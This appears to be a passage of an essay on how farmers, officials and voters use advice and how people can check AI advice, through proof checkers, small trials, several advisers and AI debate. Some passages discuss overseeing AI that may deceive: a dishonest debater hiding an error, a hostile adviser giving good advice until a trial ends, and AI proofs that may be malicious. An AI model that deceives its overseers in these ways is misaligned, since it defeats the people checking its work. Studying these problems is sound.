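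Even so, the forecast greatly changed what farmers did. Those who had expected an early monsoon, but heard it would come later, cultivated 22% less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who had expected a late monsoon cultivated 21% more and spent 31% more on seeds, labor and other inputs. Farmers who had expected roughly what the forecast predicted made no clear change.

These responses mostly cancel out in the average, so a researcher who looked only at average planting might conclude that farmers had ignored the forecast. A farmer may also fully believe the forecast and change nothing because it confirmed an existing plan. To measure uptake properly, researchers need to know what people would have done without the advice.

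Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages with the forecast. The effect on farm profits was less clear because floods hit many villages in July, and the farmers who had planted more on good advice had more to lose. Among farmers who reported no losses from floods or cyclones, those who had expected a late monsoon produced 57% more with the forecast. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

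In 2025 the Indian government texted 38.8 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that in telephone surveys in two of the states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have changed their plans anyway. Some of the farmers who didn't adjust may have believed the forecast but had no reason to change.

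The forecasts gave probabilities and covered only the monsoon's local arrival, which matters most in deciding when to sow. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the team first tested the strengths and weaknesses of different models and matched them to the need. By contrast, US intelligence agencies had built their forecasting tools without deciding who would use them. India's weather service has since launched its own AI monsoon model, as Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

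### AI forecasters of world events

Researchers also compare how well language models and people forecast political, economic and other events. They often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, still beat every language model on its ForecastBench test. Their difficulty-adjusted score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). If the trend continued, the institute expected models to catch up in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably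 understate what the best ones can do now.

People can benefit from an AI forecaster without being able to judge it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. They instructed some people's model to reason like a superforecaster, and others' to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events happen. Both models improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Without one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the superforecaster model and 29% with the overconfident one.

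The participants answered before anyone knew the outcomes, so they had no track record to judge the AI by. Even a deliberately poor forecaster may have given them useful facts or made them think harder. The improvement in accuracy therefore does not show how far they moved toward the AI's forecasts or whether they could tell good forecasts from bad ones.

### How long a track record must be

On May 15, 2026, India's weather service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26, five days earlier than usual. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes the delay and erratic rains that followed. A predicted date can be wrong, but a single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If the service had given a 70% chance of arrival by May 26, a late monsoon would not have proved it wrong, because events that a good forecaster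 gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

A wrong forecast is still some evidence that a forecast service is less accurate. Suppose a farmer thinks a rain forecast service is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or middling (right 60% of the time). After one miss, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. If the miss comes after five correct forecasts, the chance falls only from 81% to 68%.

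Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied a telephone service that provided rain forecasts to coffee farmers in southern India. After a forecast of rain that never came, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next call. This drop was 36% smaller among farmers whose early forecasts had been accurate. Extra calls explaining how to interpret probabilities also reduced the drop, but they lowered the overall share of calls answered by 3%, probably because farmers tired of the calls.

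Comparing two forecasters fairly takes more than one event. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a true 80% chance of happening. A good forecaster gives each one 80%, and a middling forecaster gives 60%. The good forecaster gets the better Brier score when an event happens (0.04 against 0.16) but the worse one when it doesn't (0.64 against 0.36), so after one event the better forecaster looks worse 20% of the time.

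The good forecaster's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28, or 0.04 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Over *n* events, the expected lead is 0.04*n* and its standard deviation is 0.16√*n*, so skill eventually outweighs luck. For the better forecaster to be ahead about 95% of the time, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations. This gives √*n* = 1.645 × 0.16 / 0.04, or about 6.6, so *n* is about 43. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

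| Middling forecaster's estimate (true chance 80%) | Good forecaster's average advantage | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | about 43 |
| 70% | 0.01 | about 170 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | about 700 |

Halving the gap between the two forecasters' estimates quadruples the number of forecasts needed. An average advantage of 0.02, like the superforecasters' lead over the best model in 2025, would require about 90 forecasts.

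These numbers are valid only if the events are independent. The 38.8 million farmers who received the AI forecasts in 2025 were all waiting for the same monsoon, so their experiences that year count as far fewer than 38.8 million independent tests. Someone who receives a new five-day rain forecast every five days can collect 43 in about seven months, but collecting 43 yearly forecasts of the monsoon's arrival would take 43 years.

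## Policy advice: what officials and voters do with expertise

A minister who takes advice on the minimum wage usually can't test it the way a farmer can test a rain forecast service over one season. The effects of a change may take years to appear, and by then she may have left office. If employment falls, she can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway, because nobody sees what would have happened under the old wage. Other economists may have told the newspapers all along that the advice was wrong. She also answers to voters, her party and colleagues, who may not want what the adviser assumes she wants.

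Randomized trials provide some of the missing comparison by assigning a policy to some people or places and not others. But ministers rarely run these trials themselves, and the trials often take place in another country.

Officials may reject good advice because they don't believe it, because they want something else, or because they can't carry it out. For example, a mayor may accept that rent control won't make more homes available but support it to protect current tenants. Another may like a proposal that no department has the staff to carry out. A World Bank (2025) presentation similarly lists evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it as conditions for evidence-based policy. Verification would address only disbelief, so officials would still reject many recommendations even if an adviser could prove every one.

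### Mayors who paid for research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with local governments in Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over policy. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise test scores in their municipality. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a real trial. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% offered at least some.

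On average, officials who saw a result gave it about a third of the weight and their own earlier estimate two thirds. People in laboratory experiments give a stranger's advice a similar weight. Officials' responses varied widely: 28% did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way toward the result, 13% overshot it and 15% moved away from it.

The officials gave the two larger studies (1,420 and 4,667 children) a weight of roughly 0.65, about twice the 0.33 they gave the two smaller ones (123 and 130). If 0.33 is right for a study of 130 children, the earlier formula for the best weight gives about 0.85 for a study of 1,420, because its error variance is about one-eleventh as large. The right weight is lower if the program's effect varies from place to place, because a larger sample doesn't remove that source of error. Still, the officials probably took too little account of sample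 size, as Hjort and colleagues also suggest.

In the second experiment, researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors, out of 1,818 at a convention, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Of those invited, 38% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised a municipality's probability of sending them by 10 percentage points.

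So research can change policy when someone brings it to the person in charge. It is less clear that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked equally well. Most of the mayors who attended probably still did not adopt the letters, although the letters are cheap and simple.

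### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied government officials, development agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops where these groups were planning trials together. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school, and did so again after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant expected.

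The government officials initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain, despite knowing less about the programs. All three groups gave good news more weight than bad news and paid too little attention to precision. Afterwards, the range in which they were 95% sure the true effect lay was 31% narrower than it should have been.

The evidence that people give good news more weight than bad news is mixed. Among participants whose weights fell between −0.5 and 1.5, good news received about 0.17 more weight. Among those whose weights fell between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.05 to 0.08, small enough to be due to chance. Hjort and colleagues found no such preference in Brazil.

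Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between the three groups. If officials and researchers respond to evidence in similar ways, much of their disagreement must come from their prior beliefs. Reporting a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval is an easy change that brought people closer to the right response.

Officials also care who recommends a program. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programs. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on school enrollment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program. Most such programs raise enrollment by less than that. To justify this preference, local experts' knowledge would have to improve enrollment by more than a typical program does, although they may know that a program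 will fail in their district for reasons a foreign trial could not reveal.

### Misreading the evidence

An official who has the data can sometimes check a claim without trusting anyone. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested whether professionals check claims well when the subject is political. It surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and DfID, the British government's aid department at the time. Some staff saw a table about whether a skin cream cured rashes, while others saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether raising the minimum wage helped the poor.

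The researchers chose numbers that mislead people who don't calculate rates. Suppose incomes rose in 200 of the 280 districts that raised the minimum wage and in 90 of the 105 that did not. The success rate is 71% in the districts that raised the wage and 86% in the others. But a reader who compares the 200 successes with the 80 failures, or with the 90 successes elsewhere, may conclude that raising the wage helped.

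When the table was about a skin cream, 65% of staff read it correctly, but only 45% did when it was about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. When the data contradicted their views, people with strong views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be right than people with neutral views.

That is much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two subjects, so a clash with people's own views probably explains only part of the gap. The minimum wage question also involved an unfamiliar reform and two competing economic theories, which may have made it harder for everyone. In a small follow-up, 81 DfID economists discussed the question in pairs and then answered it again. Their accuracy rose by 12%, though some of that may be due to practice.

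Elected politicians show a larger effect. In experiments, Danish local politicians received raw numbers on parent satisfaction at two schools, equivalent to 84% satisfied at one and 75% at the other, and had to identify the better school. When the schools had neutral names such as "School A", between 73% and 77% of politicians chose correctly. When the schools were labelled "public" and "private", 84% to 98% of politicians whose attitudes fitted the result chose correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose attitudes most opposed it.

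In another experiment, more evidence did not narrow the gap in accuracy between politicians who liked the result and those who did not. When the private provider was better, the gap grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 with five, mostly because politicians who liked the result read it more accurately. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase could have been due to chance.

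These politicians were asked about the figures in front of them, so they had everything they needed to verify the answer, and many still got it wrong. Some may have been using what they already knew about public and private services, which would be sensible for choosing a school but not for answering this question. Making advice checkable is therefore not always enough when the recipient has a stake in the conclusion.

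### Moving toward the experts

Officials may respond better to a plain statement of what experts think. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 US local and state policymakers about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. A random half of those asked about each issue first read one sentence stating what university experts had concluded, for example that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

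Lee measured both their estimates of how many experts held that view and their own policy preferences. The table shows how far the sentence moved each measure, as a share of the full scale.

| Issue | Estimate of expert agreement | Policy preference |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10% | 4% (could be chance) |
| Genetically modified food | 8% | 8% |
| Rent control | 14% | 9% |

Lee concludes that policymakers move toward the evidence whether or not it suits their party. Rent control is a partial exception. The sentence raised the share of Republicans who opposed rent control from about 49% to 70%, but the share of Democrats only from about 13% to 18%. On the full seven-point scale, the difference between the parties' shifts could be due to chance. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reproduced the analysis almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, but this checks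 the calculations and does not test whether the finding holds for other officials.

A Democratic official who supports rent control after reading the sentence may disbelieve the economists, or may believe them but care more about keeping current tenants in their homes. Lee's survey can't distinguish these explanations, because officials reported what they thought the experts believed, not whether they agreed. A researcher could do so by asking officials how rent control would affect the housing supply and, separately, how much they care about supply compared with protecting tenants. Better proof could change the first answer but not the second.

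Officials also respond to the quality of evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Evidence from several large studies raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while a single small study or an anecdote barely changed it. But it is easier for an official to state support in a survey than to commit the staff and money needed to put a policy into practice.

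### Cities that tested the advice themselves

The strongest evidence on what happens after officials are convinced comes from cities that ran their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 US cities. City staff had worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, to improve letters and emails, for example by simplifying a notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities then tested the new versions on their own residents.

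Cities adopted the new version after only 27% of trials, even though this advice was unusually easy to trust. The changes were cheap, the results were local, and the staff had helped design the trials and had cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance. Years later, staff correctly recalled the results in 14 of 15 cases.

| | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
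| Positive, but could be chance | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| Contact still worked there | 33% |
| Trial used a new letter or email | 12% |
| Trial changed one the city already sent | 67% |

A city was almost as likely to adopt a version that seemed to do worse as one that clearly worked. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, but that difference could be due to chance. Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered far more. It made a difference of 55 percentage points, when researchers and Behavioural Insights Team staff had expected 11.

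The gap was similar for online messages, so postage does not explain it. The gap also appeared between trials within the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. A city that already mails a notice every month can adopt the better version by changing the text, but if the trial created the notice, someone must set up a new routine. The cities that failed to adopt new notices mostly sent nothing.

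A rough calculation shows that more persuasion could have achieved little. Suppose that 67% of cities believed in the new version and wanted it, whether or not they already sent a similar letter, and that every willing city with an existing letter was able to adopt it. Then only about 17% of the willing cities without an existing letter managed to adopt it (0.115 / 0.667, using the unrounded rates). Among cities without an existing letter, convincing all the rest would raise adoption from 12% to 17%, while giving every willing city the means to adopt would raise it to 67%.

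DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff from trials whose positive results had not been adopted, and 45 other city policymakers, what would most help adoption. Both groups ranked getting priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. US intelligence officials likewise blamed bureaucracy more often than opaque methods when they explained why analysts ignored accurate crowd forecasts.

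The cities improved the targeted outcomes by 0.89 percentage points, about a third of the 2.70 they would have gained by adopting every effective version. These were small changes to routine letters, so the result may not carry over to a tax reform, where disbelief and conflicting goals probably matter more. For routine administration, an adviser might do more good by fitting a recommendation into something the city already does than by proving it more rigorously.

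### What voters make of experts

Officials who accept advice may still have to defend it to voters who don't. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compares how prominent economists and a sample of the US public answered the same policy questions. Their answers differed by about 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought did little to change their answers.

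Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubt the assumptions behind economists' answers. An economist may favor a carbon tax because she assumes the government will return the money to taxpayers. A voter who expects the government to waste the money can accept the economics and still oppose the tax.

Arguments seem to move people more than being told only that experts agree. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the economists' consensus and stay truthful. After three exchanges, agreement with the misconception had fallen by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

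The researchers also tested whether a warning about political bias would weaken this effect. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donation to Joe Biden's campaign.

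| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

Of the people who saw no message, 34.4% completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong warning. A general warning that AI systems may be biased, without saying in which direction, had no clear effect. People who read the strong warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more.

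The facts about Altman were true but irrelevant to whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers used them to make the same chatbot look hostile to either party, and the effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. If economists are right on these questions, the warning made people reject good advice.

A warning like this could still be useful if the chatbot were spreading falsehoods, which DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test. Suppose the warning reduced complete reversals by the same 12.3 percentage points whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and the chatbot was right in 900 of 1,000 conversations. The warning would prevent about 111 people from correcting a mistake and about 12 from adopting one. By this count, the warning would do more good than harm only if the chatbot was wrong more often than right.

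### Governments that consult AI

Some governments already take advice from AI. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published records of questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026.

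These accounts show that leaders ask AI for advice, but they do not identify a decision that the advice changed. A minister's chat log is not enough to show such a change, because she may have asked for arguments to support a decision she had already made. Governments could test for this by having officials record a provisional decision before they consult the AI and comparing it with the final one, as in the judge-adviser experiments.

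Accountability to voters may make officials reluctant to keep such records. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strong warning also lowered support for politicians using AI to gather policy information, by 0.24 standard deviations. A politician who expects that reaction has a reason to avoid even good AI advice, or to take it secretly.

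## Ways to check advice without being able to work it out yourself

A minister who lacks the expertise to redo the economists' analysis can ask an AI for a second opinion and see whether it agrees. She could also test the answer directly, try the advice on a small scale, or have two advisers argue in front of her. All of these methods require some trust, but some require much less than others.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

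In July 2026 a short answer settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so no two inputs share an output.

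On his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a counterexample that came from work with the AI model Fable. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is routine, and the result is −2 everywhere.

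Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Yet *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample by computer in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Readers who do the sums themselves have to trust only their own arithmetic and the statement of the conjecture, not Fable.

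The check is short because a single exception refutes a claim about all maps, whereas no example could have proved the conjecture if it had been true. For many questions, only one of the possible answers is easy to check. The puzzle known as 3-SAT has a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With 100 switches and 400 rules, someone who receives a solution can check it by going through the rules, while a blind search might have to try about 10³⁰ settings. But if an adviser says that no solution exists, nobody knows a short way to check that in general.

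### What a proof checker certifies

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that for some constant *c* above 0, every method for solving 3-SAT needs about 2^(*cn*) steps for the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. No collection of solved puzzles could have established that the method is this fast, because the claim covers puzzles of every size.

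OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from axioms and definitions by fixed rules. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow said he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had released its own proof, and two researchers had posted simpler ones.

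A proof checker verifies only the statement in the file, so someone must still confirm that it is the intended one. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, which would reveal the mistake. Accidentally stating a theorem too weakly is more dangerous, because the weaker theorem may have a valid proof that Lean would accept.

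In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the theorem.

Reading the statement can also be hard. One AI-generated proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

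In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked the Lean statement of the 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. A recipient who can't read Lean is now trusting Szeider on this point instead of OpenAI. This is an improvement because a statement is much shorter than a proof and many people can read it independently.

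Szeider also calculated that the new method is better than trying every setting only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the theorem is true, but the algorithm wouldn't help a company with a scheduling problem. A checker can't show whether a correct answer matters to the recipient's decision.

A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found a step where the code proves a weaker claim than the one in the text. The theorem still holds if the final formal statement is right, but an engineer who borrows an intermediate step from the paper has no guarantee that the step is correct.

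The checker can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted in July 2026. An old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers fixed their bug within an hour of the report. By October, Lean came with four extra checkers, one of which has a mathematical proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used that checker in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the checker's creator (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

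*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. In its strictest procedure, someone trustworthy writes down the theorem, and a separate tool checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. The adviser's code cannot interfere with this check. The procedure would work even if the adviser were hostile, provided the tools are sound and the person has written the right theorem.

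Believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority", as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), but this authority is a program that anyone can inspect and run, and it has no stake in the answer. Experts also took results on trust before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated proofs and relied on their authors and other readers.

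In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable papers use up the attention this requires. A recipient who needs only a yes or no can do without that process, but one who wants to know where else the result applies probably needs it.

### Trying advice on a small scale

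Most advice has no formal statement to check, but a recipient can sometimes try it on some cases first and see what happens. A city advised to send a new tax letter can send it to half of its residents and compare the two groups' payments. This can show whether the letter works even if nobody understands why. The city still has to trust that the two groups were alike to begin with, and that everyone else will respond as the test group did.

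Detecting a small effect takes a large trial. Suppose 20% of residents pay on time and the new letter would raise this to 22%. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual standards. Penda's later trial in Nairobi followed 9,347 patients and still did not establish whether its AI tool reduced treatment failures.

Rare harms are even easier to miss. If a treatment seriously injures 1% of patients, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a trial of 300 people will be injured, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A trial with no injuries is therefore compatible with a treatment that would injure 10,000 people in a million. If the injury takes five years to appear, a one-year trial won't detect it, however many people take part.

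A trial can miss effects that appear only when many people follow the advice. One farmer who plants more because of a good monsoon forecast earns more, but if a million farmers do so, the crop's price may fall. A hostile adviser could also give good advice until the trial ends.

When a decision is irreversible, the recipient can sometimes try something else first, leaving the irreversible step for later if it is needed. A patient with appendicitis, for example, can start with antibiotics and have her appendix removed later if they fail. She still has to trust someone's judgment that waiting is safe, because an appendix can burst.

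### Asking several advisers

Running a proof through several checkers helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. De Moura notes that lean4lean, another Lean checker, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the design. Its approval of the false Collatz proof would therefore have been no further evidence that the proof was correct.

There is a simple formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra advisers. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance *s*², and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is

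*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent advisers has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For five advisers with a correlation of 0.5, this is 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 100 advisers | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
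| 0 | 3 | 5 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred advisers provide less information than two independent ones. A patient would learn more from one doctor who has different training and uses a different test than from ten who read the same scan. But she usually can't measure the correlation, because that requires knowing when the advisers were wrong.

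*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use panels of AI advisers. Each of 260 people in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

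Three AIs were better than one for predicting incomes (74% correct versus 71%) and dates (68% versus 64%), but made no clear difference for reoffending. Five were not clearly better than one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

If three AIs were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But these AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. In the dating task, people with three advisers still did slightly worse than they would have by copying one.

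The table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
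| Dating | Split | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more willing to switch answers, whether or not the panel was right. Giving a unanimous panel more weight is reasonable, since unanimous panels are usually right more often. But people gained almost no ability to tell which unanimous panels were wrong. A single dissenter made them more likely to keep their original answer, correct or not. With five advisers, a three-to-two split left people no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

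### Checking an institution's advice with a personal AI

People can also compare an institution's recommendation with their own AI assistant's answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institution that expects this and can predict the assistant's answer, perhaps by asking the same assistant. The institution then exaggerates its recommendation in the opposite direction.

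Suppose the right answer is 100, and both the employee and her assistant estimate 100. The institution wants her to settle on 120. She averages everything she hears, giving each source equal weight, and doesn't suspect exaggeration. The table shows the institution's best recommendation under the model.

| Share of employees who consult an assistant | Institution recommends | Final answer without assistant | Final answer with assistant |
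|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 120 | – |
| Half | 146 | 123 | 115 |
| All | 160 | – | 120 |

When half of the employees check, the checkers are partly protected, but the others end up further from the truth than if nobody had checked. When everyone checks, the institution gets exactly what it wants. Cross-checking protects people better if the institution can't predict the second source, or if people treat a large disagreement as a warning instead of averaging the two answers. If the institution is honest and the assistant is wrong, the same exaggeration helps the employee.

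Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When players saw recommendations from both an institution's AI and a personal AI, they gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. When consulting the personal AI took an extra step, some players didn't consult it, and others tried but got no answer. Adjusting the institution's advice to offset the personal AI's errors made players' final forecasts more accurate on average, though not perfect.

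### Letting advisers argue

Advisers who disagree can also argue in front of the recipient. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If two advisers disagree about the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument, they can find the first step they dispute by repeatedly halving the section that contains it. Ten halvings are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the recipient then has to assess only that step.

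*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an encouraging early experiment in which AI models argued for opposing answers to questions about stories. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. But the judges could have understood the stories themselves and lacked only access to them. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could rely on some of the evidence without trusting either side.

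A patient listening to two surgeons has a different problem, because more quotations from her notes won't help her understand what the notes mean. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested a somewhat closer case, in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Those who saw two AIs argue were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from one. However, the study compared people with different prior beliefs and did not isolate a gap in skill.

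The 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues involved questions that many participants lacked the skill to answer, but participants had only one adviser, an AI. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. These rates allow a rough estimate of what a debate might achieve. If the strength of arguments follows a normal distribution, the rates imply that arguments for the right answer are stronger by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. Someone who heard an independent argument for each side and chose the stronger would then be right about 59% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

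Real debaters might do better than this because they can point out each other's mistakes, or worse if the dishonest one is more skilled. In Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, showing people an argument for a second answer made them doubt the AI without clearly making them more accurate. The volunteers' chess games were a small example of the same difficulty, since the honest adviser's warnings did little to help a beginner who couldn't follow them.

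Narrowing the dispute to one step doesn't always work either. Beth Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many plausible steps that the honest one, despite knowing it is wrong, can't find the mistake and so can't show the judge which step to examine.

### From proofs to long-range policy

Which check is best depends mainly on whether the question has a short test, and on how soon the world provides an answer.

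| Question | Most useful check | What the recipient still trusts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
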